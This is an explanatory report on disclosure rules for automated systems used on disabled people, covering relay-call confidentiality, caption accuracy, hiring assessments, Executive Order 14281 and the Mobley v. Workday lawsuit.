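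Other systems collect data that can reveal a disability, even though they are not designed to detect one. Aboulafia and Claypool describe software that schools use to monitor pupils' searches and chats, which can flag words associated with depression even if the pupil is not in crisis. In one survey they cite, 88% of teachers reported that their school used such software. They also describe exam software that led to the removal of disabled students for "atypical eye movements", and workplace monitoring that may flag an employee who takes extra breaks for food or medication. Anyone who can read these records could guess at the person's health.

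Many of the guesses would be wrong. Imagine a tool that screens 10,000 applicants for a condition that 50 of them have. It correctly flags 90% of people with the condition and wrongly flags 5% of those without it. The share of flagged applicants who actually have the condition is

$$\frac{0.90 \times 50}{0.90 \times 50 + 0.05 \times 9{,}950} \approx \frac{45}{543} \approx 8\%$$

About 498 healthy applicants would have a suspected illness on file. If the employer rejected them for that reason, the "regarded as" branch of the ADA could protect them, but they would have to find out first. A notice that listed only "usage data" would give them no warning. A useful notice would also list what the system infers from the data it collects.

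### The confidentiality that relay callers already have

People who use telephone relay services, including deaf callers and callers with speech disabilities, have much stronger protection. Congress established the national programme in Title IV of the ADA, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service, sets the rules.

eCFR's *Miscellaneous Rules Relating to Common Carriers* generally bars relay providers and their human operators from disclosing the content of a relayed conversation. They also generally may not keep a record of that content after the call ends, even if state or local law would require it. As an exception, an operator who repeats the words of a caller with a speech disability may keep information for the caller's next calls if the caller asks, but only until those calls are complete. Operators also may not intentionally alter what people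 say.

A provider can explain most of this in a few lines. CapTel, a captioned telephone service, tells customers that it erases the content of each conversation when the call ends. Callers are protected whether or not they read the notice. The FCC treats privacy as part of giving disabled callers a service equivalent to an ordinary telephone, whose users don't expect the company to keep a transcript.

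The rule still applies when software replaces human operators. The FCC allowed providers to produce captions with speech recognition alone if they met the same confidentiality standard. By January 2026, two companies offered a relay service without a human operator, using software to turn speech into text and the user's typing into speech, according to the FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026).

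However, the rule applies to relay providers and generally wouldn't cover a meeting platform's own captions, a speech app or a chatbot that reads letters aloud. A hard-of-hearing customer who phones the bank through a captioned telephone service has a federal guarantee that the provider won't keep the conversation, but may have only the platform's privacy policy when talking to the bank on an ordinary video platform.

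A confidentiality rule also needs enforcement. The FCC's *In the Matter of CaptionCall, LLC* (2024) settled an investigation into a captioning company that had kept call content after calls ended. CaptionCall agreed to repay $12 million to the fund that finances relay services, pay a $5 million civil penalty, give up claims to about $13.7 million and spend at least $4 million on privacy and data protection. The settlement also covered other problems, including payments the company had received for ineligible minutes, so these sums don't show what the privacy violations alone would have cost.

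CaptionCall reported the problem itself, under the terms of an earlier settlement. It had kept some call content for three years before discovering the mistake, according to Telecompetitor, a telecommunications news site. During that time, even an honest notice would have given customers false information, because the company didn't know it was keeping the content. The settlement required it to make an inventory of its data and adopt a retention schedule. To answer the three questions accurately, any company needs similar records and someone to check them.

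### What a person needs to know before using a service

These proposals and rules suggest a short list of what a disabled person would need in order to choose:

- the data the service collects, including anything it infers about health or disability
- how long it keeps the data, and whether a user can have them deleted
- which other organisations receive the data, and for what purpose
- how the service is known to fail for people with particular impairments
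- what accessible alternative exists, and how to get it

The first three would let the tablet user decide whether to type a message to a psychiatrist. The information about alternatives makes the rest practical, since someone with no other option can't act on what they have learned. Federal rules already require hotels to describe their accessible features to people booking a room, so disclosure before use is not new in disability law.

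Known failures are the hardest to report well. AFB, the American Foundation for the Blind, wants developers to tell users how accurate AI outputs are, but a single accuracy figure can mislead. Captioning services often use the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the software got wrong, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added and $N$ the number of words spoken. The FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2021), a decision on whether ClearCaptions could offer fully automatic captions, reports tests by the agency's National Test Lab. The median error rate for automatic captions ranged from 3.5% to 14.8%, depending on the type of call. Services with human assistants did worse, with averages from 8.9% to 19.5%. Speech recognition has improved since 2021, so these figures are more useful as an example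 of what to disclose than as a guide to current products.

The formula counts a missing "um" and a missing "not" as one error each, though only the missing "not" could change a doctor's instructions. The effect of an error also depends on the user. In its 2026 proposal, the FCC wrote that most users of captioned telephones combine the captions with their remaining hearing, while most users of text relay depend on the text alone. Captioned telephone users can sometimes hear that a caption is wrong. The agency therefore asked whether text relay should have to meet a stricter accuracy standard.

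The submission to the White House mentions speech data that leave out people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech slurred or slow. A voice assistant trained on such data could have a very low overall error rate and still be useless to them. They would need to know its error rate for dysarthric speech, or at least that the company never tested it on such speech.

Much of this information exists before a captioning service opens to the public, but little of it reaches the people who choose between services. ClearCaptions had to support its claims about accuracy, delay, privacy and emergency calls before the FCC would certify it. TDI, which represents deaf and hard-of-hearing consumers, complains that they lack information about the quality and privacy of automatic captioning. In a 2026 proposal, the FCC asks whether it should publish test results for text relay, perhaps on a public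 dashboard.

For hiring tests, some of the evidence would have to come from disabled people. In *Screened Out*, a CDT study by Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024), disabled workers reported accessibility barriers and biases in digital assessments. A vendor that watched 10 people with hand tremors play Ruth's shape game would probably discover the problem with the 1.5-second limit on the first day. It could then warn employers and applicants, or change the game.

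### What a person needs to contest a decision

Someone who has already received a rejection or a smaller budget needs different information, most of it about their own case. Supporters of disclosure could ask for the inputs the system used, the source of each input, the criterion the system applied, the person responsible for the decision and the route of appeal. The table matches these five items to the elements of a screen-out claim under Title I.

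| Information | Example | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs used | Ruth's clicks and pointer movements on each screen | Her disability lowered the score |
| Source of each input | The game, her resume or another company's database | Her disability lowered the score, and a data error did not; a corrected work history can also show that she is qualified |
| Criterion applied | At least 28 right answers, with 1.5 seconds for each | She lost the interview because of the score |
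| Person responsible | The manager who chose the cut-off, and anyone who reviewed the rejection | The score caused the rejection, and no one made a separate judgement |
| Route of appeal | An address for requesting a retest, with a deadline | No element of the screen-out claim, but a refused request can support an accommodation claim |

The inputs matter most to Ruth because they bear on the element that is hardest to prove. If the vendor's log showed that her pointer was moving towards the correct shape on 20 of the screens she missed, she could argue that her real score was 31, above the cut-off, instead of 11. If it showed her pointer moving towards the wrong shapes, she would at least learn before suing that her case was weak.

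Ruth also needs to know what the criterion was to challenge the employer's business-necessity defence. Nothing in the table proves that she has a disability, but she and her doctor already have that evidence.

A missing input may matter most to the care recipient. A full list of the answers used to set the budget would show whether the formula left out seizures at night or the assessor entered "none". An omission from the formula supports a request for an exception, but if the assessor entered "none", the recipient should dispute that entry first.

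The law determines how much of this a claimant needs. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (Binns and Kirkham, 2021) explains the British rule on indirect discrimination, which concerns practices that apply to everyone but put one group at a disadvantage. The claimant must show that the practice disadvantages both them and others who share their protected characteristic. They do not have to explain why, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Essop v Home Office* (2017).

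This could help someone who faces software that nobody can explain. A British claimant might succeed without the equivalent of Ruth's pointer log if they could show the disadvantage another way. But they would still need to know that the employer used the test and how it affected people like them, and applicants rarely see anyone else's results. Binns and Kirkham add that organisations often fail to follow equality law, largely because individuals have to bring cases and bear the cost and risk. Better disclosure would reduce part of that burden.

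### How far existing documents go

Developers and vendors already write several kinds of documentation. Datasheets describe a dataset, model cards describe a machine-learning model, and FactSheets, which IBM researchers developed, can describe a whole AI service. An accessibility conformance report describes how well a product meets technical accessibility standards. Vendors usually write it on a form called the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT). In 2025 Apple announced app store labels that list an app's accessibility features, such as support for a screen reader, voice control, larger text and captions.

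| Document | Help in deciding whether to use a service | Help in contesting a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | May reveal that the data left out disabled people | Little, because it describes a dataset and not the person's own record |
| Model card | May describe known failures, if the developer tested for them | May describe the model's limits in general |
| FactSheet | May cover known failures, testing and data security | May describe the general inputs and method |
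| Conformance report | Shows barriers in the interface, sometimes by type of impairment | Can support a claim that the interface was the barrier |
| Apple label | Shows which accessibility features an app supports | Very little |

None of these documents covers either list in full, mainly because they were written for other readers. Datasheets and model cards help developers choose data and models. Mei and colleagues think they help the public mainly by letting downstream developers describe their own products more honestly. This requires each company in the chain to pass the information on, and they doubt that companies will do so without strong rules and norms, asking about privacy, "why provide true privacy when you can lie?"

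FactSheets come closer because they can cover a service from its purpose to its operation. Hind, Houde and colleagues (2019), in *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, tested FactSheets with nine developers in their own organisation. They gave each developer a sample FactSheet of 39 questions and answers, and asked them to write one for a model of their own. The questions covered intended uses, unsuitable uses, test results, possible bias, consent and the security of user data. None covered how long the service keeps a user's data, who else receives the data or whether disabled people can use the service.

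The developers had trouble even with the existing questions. Most assumed that bias was not an issue for their model and tended to mark the question as not applicable, though further questioning revealed that bias could be an issue. Some had forgotten what they had done. In one case it took several hours over two days to reconstruct how a data scientist had altered a dataset of only 1,000 rows, even though the data scientist was available to help. Several worried about revealing proprietary details. Six of the developers later tried a version with 10 questions and still found it difficult and slow.

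This was a small experiment at one company in 2019, and newer tools can record more of the process automatically. But its finding about bias is a serious concern for disabled people. A developer can honestly write that a hiring model does not use disability as an input without considering that employment gaps or slow clicks may act as proxies for it. Disabled readers would learn little from such a document and might feel more confident than they should.

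Conformance reports deal directly with access. Some versions of the template cover how the product works for people without vision, without hearing or with limited use of their hands. The vendor rates each item with terms such as "supports" or "partially supports". This may be the most useful document for a blind applicant who wants to know whether an online test will work with a screen reader.

However, the reports cover the interface, not the scoring. An interview tool could have perfect captions and keyboard controls and still give an autistic applicant a low mark for facial expression. The reports can also miss interface problems, such as the time limit in Ruth's game. The main web accessibility standard requires products to let users adjust most time limits, but it exempts limits that are essential to the activity. The vendor might argue that a test of quick attention needs the 1.5-second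 limit, and report no failure. Apple's labels are similarly limited. An app can support every listed feature and still sell its users' conversations, though Apple covers data collection in a separate privacy label.

The accuracy of both formats is uncertain because vendors normally complete the template themselves and app developers declare their own features for Apple's labels. A user who reads "supports" usually has only the company's claim to rely on. Even honest self-reports can be wrong, as the developers who dismissed the question about bias showed. Captioned telephones have a better system. ClearCaptions submitted its own tests and those of a consultant it had hired, but the FCC's lab also tested the platform, so readers of the FCC decision can compare the company's claims with the lab's results.

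The FactSheet method could produce documentation closer to the two lists. In *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020) argue that "one size does not fit all" and recommend writing different versions for different readers. They recommend first interviewing the people who will use the document about the decisions they have to make. Their example readers are mostly model testers, business owners and regulators, but a vendor could also interview people who use screen readers or speech devices. These users would probably ask for information on retention periods and accessible alternatives, which developers didn't think to include.

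The result would also have to be readable. The White House submission warns that an explanation of an algorithm may itself be inaccessible, for example if a blind person receives it as a chart without a text description. After publishing a report on disability data and bias, CDT issued a plain-language edition that addresses disabled readers directly, *To Make Technology Better for Disabled People, Start by Fixing Disability Data* (Aboulafia, Bogen and colleagues, 2024). A vendor could likewise write a two-page guide for applicants and a longer technical record for researchers. The employer would have to add the cut-off score, whom to contact about accommodations, and how to appeal.

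## Two arguments against relying on disclosure duties

Companies that make automated systems argue that disclosure duties fall on the wrong party, reveal too much and punish firms that test their products. The present US administration attacks the kind of liability that gives bias figures much of their legal importance. Some disability scholars and advocates also doubt disclosure, but because they think it leaves harmful systems in use and gives disabled people more work.

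### What vendors say about their role

Derek Mobley brought a discrimination suit in 2023 against Workday, whose software employers use to sort job applications. In ITPro's report on the suit, *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a Workday spokesperson said that the company's tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control of hiring. If so, a rule that made Workday explain rejections would target the wrong company. Workday can describe its software, but it may not know why an employer wanted five years' experience or what a recruiter thought of a candidate.

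The strength of this argument depends on how employers use the results. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the first 50 applications. The recruiter makes a real decision about those 50. The other 950 lose because of the ranking, even though the employer was free to read further. Only employers and vendors have the records that would show how often this happens. If vendors are right about their role, that affects only who owes which disclosure, and employers still can't document training data they have never seen.

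The spokesperson also said that the technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". One advantage of this is that software that never receives a person's disability status can't leak it. A vendor that wanted to compare results by disability would have to collect or infer information that the ADA generally keeps from employers before a job offer. HireVue, which sells video interviews, applied for a patent on software that infers disability. According to *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019), the system finds patterns of speech and behaviour in videos of people who identify as disabled, then looks for the same patterns in later candidates and adjusts their scores. The stated purpose was to reduce bias, but Whittaker and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees employers would use it that way.

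However, the ADA's screen-out provision covers a criterion that excludes disabled people whether or not the software has information about their disability. The judge in the Workday case refused to dismiss a claim that the software filters people by proxies such as employment gaps. Tech Policy Press' *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate* describes a 2024 complaint in which the ACLU alleged that tests from another vendor, Aon, measure general traits such as "positivity" and "liveliness", which have no clear connection with particular jobs and can screen out disabled people. Autistic applicants can score badly on a test even if nobody programmed it to detect autism. These are allegations, but a statement about the software's inputs doesn't rebut them.

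### Secrets, gaming and test results

A company may have spent years developing its scoring method, and a competitor who reads the weights can quickly copy it. Publication permanently destroys the secret, while each applicant gains little from it. Public agencies also make this objection, as Idaho did when people asked how the state set their care budgets.

The objection is much stronger for some kinds of information than for others. Ruth, the applicant with a hand tremor, needed to know before the test that she would have 1.5 seconds and would be using a mouse. A competitor could learn both by playing the game once. The training data and exact weights are more sensitive, but a vendor could show them to a regulator or an independent tester without publishing them. An agency that uses a care formula has no competitors to fear, although a contractor that wrote it might.

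Vendors can also argue that applicants will game any system they understand. If a vendor announced that its resume scanner rewards the phrase "project management", applicants would add the phrase and employers would learn less about all of them. People who can pay for coaching would benefit most. Similarly, an applicant who knows that a personality test rewards optimism can claim to be an optimist.

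But knowing about the 1.5-second limit wouldn't help most players spot a shape faster. A vendor could tell applicants what its test measures and keep the questions secret, much as schools do with exams. If an applicant can beat a tool just by learning what it measures, the tool is probably a poor measure of ability, and the employer has a reason to replace it. Secrecy also protects employers less than it used to because, as ITPro reports, candidates already use AI to improve their interview answers.

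The objection about test results is harder to answer. Suppose one vendor asks 10 people with hand tremors to play its game, and eight fail. If it publishes the result, Ruth's lawyer can quote it in court. A second vendor sells a nearly identical game but has never tested it on anyone with a tremor, so it has no result for the lawyer to quote. A law that required companies to publish only the results they already had would reward the second vendor for not testing.

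Whittaker and colleagues write that employers hold the results that could show a pattern of discrimination and have no reason to share them.

A better law would require vendors to test their systems as well as publish the results, so that they could not benefit from avoiding tests. It could also give them time to fix a problem before anyone could use the results in court. The vendors' objection is therefore a good argument against a weak disclosure duty, but it supports a stronger duty than most of them would want.

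### The reasoning of Executive Order 14281

Employers have reason to worry about bias figures if someone can sue over them. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, attacks disparate impact, the legal theory behind many such suits. The order contains nothing about disclosing how software works.

The text, which the Federal Register (2025) printed five days later, starts from the principle that the law guarantees "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes" and treats people as individuals, not as members of a group. Trump argues that disparate-impact liability violates this principle because it creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever results differ between races, sexes or similar groups. He says the presumption applies even if nobody meant to discriminate and everyone had an equal chance.

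Trump then argues that an employer that fears the presumption will watch its results by race and adjust its hiring until they match. That requires taking race into account, so a law against discrimination ends up requiring it. He concludes that the liability conflicts with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. He adds that employers give up "bona fide job-oriented evaluations" for fear of lawsuits, and that applicants miss jobs that would suit them. The order therefore sets a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

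New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam after almost everyone who scored high enough for promotion was white and nobody was Black. The city said it feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that throwing out the results discriminated against the firefighters who passed, because the city had no strong evidence that the exam was unlawful.

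In its reply, *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, accuses the President of misstating the law. In a disparate-impact case, a plaintiff must show a substantial disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity, and if it succeeds, the plaintiff has to identify a less discriminatory alternative. Title VII also bans quotas. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims in housing, and Justice Kennedy wrote that the existing limits on liability avoid serious constitutional questions.

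The coalition is right about what the law requires. Trump's claim about incentives is harder to dismiss, because a cautious employer may balance its results to avoid the cost of a lawsuit it would eventually win.

### How far the order fits the ADA

The order mentions race throughout, and sex and age in places, but never disability. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), also concentrates on race. Yet the order directed the Attorney General and the EEOC's chair to review disparate-impact cases under "every Federal civil rights law", which includes the ADA. The EEOC's own commentary classifies the defences to screen-out claims under disparate impact. An agency could therefore apply the order to disability. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC later told its field offices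 to close disparate-impact investigations, although it also filed 34 ADA suits in fiscal 2025.

This reasoning doesn't apply well to disability, though. An employer would balance its results only if doing so protected it from liability. In the earlier example of a memory game, disabled applicants passed at 95% of the rate of other applicants, and the two blind applicants could still bring a claim. Hiring more people with diabetes wouldn't have protected the employer from that claim. It could avoid liability by giving the blind applicants a version they could use, or by proving that the job required the game and that no accommodation would work. Both involve looking at particular people and a particular job, which is what the order asks employers to do.

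The constitutional argument is weaker too. Courts review government decisions based on race most strictly, but in *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985) the Supreme Court declined to treat intellectual disability similarly. An employer that changes a test for disabled applicants also avoids New Haven's problem, at least under the ADA. Since 2008, 42 U.S.C. 12201(g) has barred claims under the Act that someone was discriminated against for not having a disability.

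Most importantly, Congress wrote the screen-out rule and the duty to accommodate into the statute, so a president can't repeal them. The order also directs agencies to act consistently with applicable law. In *The A in DEIA*, Colker (2026) argues that the obligations described in the ADA guidance the administration withdrew in March 2025 still apply, though people and businesses will find it harder to learn about them. Colker, a law professor, also criticises a memo from the government's personnel office for confusing two statutes. The memo told agencies to keep disability accommodations required by the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Rehabilitation Act or related laws, but the Civil Rights Act doesn't require disability accommodations.

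One part of Trump's practical argument does apply here. Employers can't foresee every impairment, and the ADA lets a single applicant challenge a test that works well for nearly everyone else. An employer worried about such challenges might drop structured tests and rely on informal interviews, which can be just as unfair to an autistic applicant and leave less of a record. The Act reduces this risk by letting employers keep their production standards and defend tests that the job requires, though employers may not find that reassuring.

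The order's principle also raises doubts about the software. *Differences That Make a Difference* (2022), a book chapter, describes computational profiling as estimating what people will do from the behaviour of groups they belong to. A tool that scores applicants by their resemblance to successful employees does something similar. Someone who wants employers to judge each applicant individually has good reason to ask how such a tool works.

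### Why notice and consent may not help

Whittaker and colleagues, who wrote their report after a 2019 workshop that brought together disability scholars and AI developers, share one of the vendors' doubts about transparency. They argue that even if companies opened their systems to inspection, examining an algorithm often wouldn't answer questions about bias or effectiveness. This is plausible for a neural network that scores faces, which may have millions of parameters, but much less so for a care formula with 30 weights, where a reader could see that no question covers seizures at night.

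A broader objection from this side is that notice leaves the disabled person to deal with the problem. Mobley says he was turned down between 80 and 100 times. An applicant who applied for 100 jobs, and each time spent 15 minutes on the employer's notice and another 15 requesting a different test, would do 50 hours of unpaid work, most of which other applicants can skip. Newman-Griffis and colleagues see a similar pattern in sign-language gloves, which put the work of communicating on deaf people instead of having hearing people communicate differently.

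People who ask for a different test can also lose privacy, because they have to reveal a disability before the employer has decided whether to interview them. Whittaker and colleagues warn that disclosing a disability can put jobs and insurance at risk. One participant in their workshop couldn't buy life insurance because of an anxiety disorder. The Inclusive Design Research Centre, a Canadian research group, lists the same trade-off among the risks of AI, because the information people share to get support may be misused.

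Some people with prosthetic limbs, like users of captions and speech devices, can't realistically refuse consent. Whittaker and colleagues cite the poet Jillian Weise, whose prosthetic leg collects and transmits data. Technicians told Weise to walk an average amount each day, and Weise writes that the insurer could pull the data and decide that the leg hadn't been used enough to justify the next one. Even if a notice fully described how the data could be used, Weise would still have to choose between keeping the data private and using the leg. The confidentiality rule for relay calls is closer to what these critics want because it doesn't depend on the caller's consent to a privacy policy.

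Their argument against relying on notice alone is convincing, but notice can still be useful. Weise could write about the insurer only because someone had explained the arrangement. A disability organisation that collected several such accounts could ask a legislature to restrict what insurers do with the data. Employers could also eliminate much of the 50 hours by offering the alternative test in the notice and letting people select it with a button, without asking why.

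### Systems that favour the typical case

Disclosure can also make a harmful system look respectable. An employer that has posted a notice and published an audit can point to both when someone complains. Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre, thinks the audits have the same flaw as the systems they certify.

Treviranus (2024) argues in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference* that statistical systems favor the average even if the training data include disabled people in proportion to their numbers. In an invented example of how this could happen, a developer tries two versions of a tool on 10,000 people, 200 of whom have unusual needs.

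| | Errors among 9,800 typical people | Errors among 200 people with unusual needs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 196 (2%) | 100 (50%) | 97.0% |
| Version B | 392 (4%) | 20 (10%) | 95.9% |

A developer who goes by overall accuracy will choose version A, which fails half of the people with unusual needs. More data in the same proportions wouldn't change the choice. An auditor who reported 97% accuracy would then approve version A.

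Breaking the results down by disability might not expose the problem, because the 200 people probably aren't alike. In University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*, Treviranus describes plotting the answers from decades of asking people what they need to thrive. Eighty percent of the answers cluster in the central fifth of the space, and the rest are scattered across the other four-fifths, further and further from each other. If the 200 people had 40 different conditions, an auditor would have about five people for each. Treviranus says assessors dismiss harms to such small groups as anecdotal.

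A machine-learning model can apply different rules to different people if it has enough examples of each, so Treviranus goes too far in claiming that AI's conclusions hold only for the average. But there are few examples of people with uncommon combinations of impairments. Guo and colleagues made this narrower claim in 2019, writing that AI techniques may overlook disabled people as outliers even when the data include them (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2026). Models have improved since then, but a developer with a more capable model can still choose version A.

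Some of the remedies the Inclusive Design Research Centre proposes are forms of testing and disclosure. It wants developers to report the lowest accuracy for any subgroup alongside the average. It also wants impact assessments that separate results by disability to be completed before anyone uses the system. But it considers these assessments insufficient, and recommends that nobody rely on AI for people or situations unlike those in the training data. An agency could follow this recommendation by sending unusual cases to a human assessor, if it could recognise them.

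### Limits on use, and disabled people as designers

In *Areas of Strategic Visibility*, Mankoff, Kasnitz and colleagues (2022) discuss biometrics, software that identifies people or infers things about them from their bodies or behaviour. They propose a general rule that nobody should deploy an algorithm that puts part of the population at risk. This rule would stop some systems before they reached anyone.

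They also propose that no agency providing disability benefits or services should require biometric evidence of disability or treat it as sufficient proof. They base this on the ADA, which protects people whom others regard as impaired. A sensor that measures how someone walks can't detect how other people treat them. The argument applies less directly to benefits programmes, many of which define disability more narrowly than the ADA does. But an agency that relied on a gait sensor could still miss people whose need for help doesn't show in the way they walk.

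The general rule is too strict if taken literally. Automatic captions that get a doctor's instructions wrong put people at risk, but banning captions would leave many deaf people worse off. Treviranus calls AI "life changing" when it turns speech or images into a form a disabled person can use. Mankoff and colleagues themselves note that face recognition may be easier than a passcode for someone with limited dexterity. Human interviewers and care assessors also make mistakes about disabled people, so a ban could replace one risk with another.

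*Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* repeats the general rule and also calls for benchmarks to show whether an application is "sufficiently unbiased to be safe for deployment". That implies a threshold, which someone has to set. It would make sense to set a much stricter one for systems that others use on disabled people than for tools that disabled people choose for themselves. Someone who uses captions takes on the risk in order to follow a conversation, whereas an applicant rejected after facial analysis gets no benefit in return for it.

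A ban also needs evidence that a system is dangerous, which disclosure can provide. Mankoff and colleagues accept this point and call transparency critical to making safe choices about services and to enforcing disabled people's rights in court, so they object only to relying on disclosure alone.

They also want disabled people to be paid to take part in design from the start, and to hold technical jobs and leadership positions. One reason is that, as Whittaker and colleagues report, developers spent years producing sign-language recognition systems of little use to deaf people, largely because they hadn't involved deaf people in the work. Hiring disabled people won't be enough, because many of the tools programmers need don't work with screen readers.

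Participation can easily become a formality. Newman-Griffis and colleagues cite research showing that companies often ask marginalised groups to comment on a design that is already settled, then change little. Even when participation is genuine, participants can't speak for every disabled person, since a blind designer may know no more about tremors than a sighted one. Participants would be more useful if they had documentation of what the system does and whom it has failed, and the authority to delay its release.

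### Questions of fact that divide all the views

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much risk to a few people a benefit to many can justify. Others depend on facts:

- **Do lawsuits bring out the evidence?** People who think the ADA already covers automated systems depend on discovery to reach the test results, logs and formulas. If most cases end before that stage, or the documents stay secret, a right to sue may tell later applicants very little.
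- **Does forced disclosure change outcomes?** Supporters of documentation expect companies and agencies to correct problems that others can see. Vendors predict copying, gaming and less testing, while disability scholars fear that a published audit will protect a bad system. Places that have already required disclosure should show some of these effects.
- **Can people use what they are told?** A notice helps if the person reads it in time, understands it and has another option. If few people manage all this, limits on use become more attractive, and so does documentation written for organisations that can act on people's behalf.
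- **Who can enforce the rules?** A duty may mean little if only an agency can enforce it and the agency has other priorities. A private right of action, which lets the affected person sue, avoids that problem but requires a lawyer, money and some idea that software was involved.

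## What job applicants have learned from the Workday and HireVue cases

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, and almost four years later no court has decided whether the company's software discriminates against anyone. In *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), published by Claims Journal, Reuters calls the case the first proposed class action to broadly target the algorithms behind AI screening software. That makes it the best available test of whether a lawsuit can uncover evidence that a vendor doesn't publish. A second dispute, over a video interview on HireVue's platform, shows what an applicant can prove without seeing how the software works.

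### Whether an applicant can sue the vendor

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's screening tools, and that every one turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. Many of the jobs required a Workday-branded assessment or a personality test. Mobley alleges that people with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse on these tests and that the tests can reveal their conditions.

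Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she found that he had not shown how the discrimination laws applied to Workday, which wasn't the employer. Mobley filed a new version, and that April the EEOC asked to submit a brief supporting him. Workday objected, but Lin accepted the brief because the case raised questions courts had not yet decided. The EEOC relied partly on guidance it later deleted, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

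On July 12, 2024, Lin let most of the new complaint proceed (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). The ADA and the laws on race and age discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere had held that an outside company becomes an agent when an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform themselves. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers handed its software two such functions, rejecting candidates and choosing whom to interview. Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading resumes.

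Workday replied that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do, and does not let anyone sue the agent. Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor whose tool rejects every applicant who graduated from a historically Black college, without the employers' knowledge. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable under Workday's reading.

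Disabled applicants need this argument less, since an employer can violate the ADA's screen-out rule without knowing what its software does. The ruling still helps them, because one suit against a vendor can cover hundreds of employers, and the vendor is the party that knows how the tool works.

Lin rejected Mobley's other main theory, that Workday is an employment agency, because he had not alleged that it finds workers for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. Under her ruling, a vendor whose software merely applies criteria set by an employer is no more liable than the maker of a spreadsheet. An applicant rejected under an employer's own rule against employment gaps would have to sue the employer.

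Taking the complaint as true, Lin inferred from the number and timing of the rejections, along with Mobley's allegation of biased training data, that the software might be rejecting him for something other than his qualifications. A Workday witness later gave figures that help to show how strong this inference is. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about 7.6 offers for every 100 applications. If each application had an independent 7.6% chance, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be

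$$(1 - 0.076)^{100} \approx 0.0004$$

or about 1 in 2,700. But for someone with a 2% chance each time, it would be $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. Chances vary enormously between applicants and jobs, and among millions of applicants many will have long runs of bad luck. Mobley's record was a fair reason to look further. It couldn't show by itself that the software discriminated, or whether his disability, age or race had anything to do with it.

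### Fifteen thousand people and a list of customers

In May 2025, Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let Mobley notify people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and invite them to opt in to his age claim. This procedure, called a collective action, comes from wage law and is also available for age discrimination claims. At first, the plaintiff only has to make substantial allegations that the people invited are in a similar position. Mobley can't use a collective action for his ADA claim, so to represent other disabled applicants he needs a class action, which has stricter requirements.

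Workday argued that the collective had no members because the company "does not offer 'employment recommendations'" and so had never denied anyone a recommendation. Lin answered by citing Workday's own description of its Candidate Skills Match feature. The feature extracts the skills in a job posting and in an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", unless the result is pending or it can't produce a score. Employers choose whether to turn it on. Workday gave this description in discovery, and it now appears in a public order, but applicants still can't see their own ratings.

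Lin set three conditions for membership. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the person's application; the result must not have been a recommendation to hire; and either the employer must have received that result or Workday must have rejected the application automatically. Members didn't have to show they were qualified for the jobs, though their qualifications could affect their right to damages. For an order to stop the practice, it was enough that they had been unable to compete on equal terms and intended to apply through Workday again.

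Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, and that it had no way to tell how old the applicants were. Lin thought Workday could often estimate their ages from graduation years. Disability can't be estimated in a similar way, because resumes rarely reveal conditions such as epilepsy.

In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to people scored or screened by the AI features of HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024. She ordered Workday to identify the customers that used those features. On October 7, 2025, more than two and a half years after Mobley sued, the plaintiffs' lawyers received a customer list with the names of employers they could ask for records.

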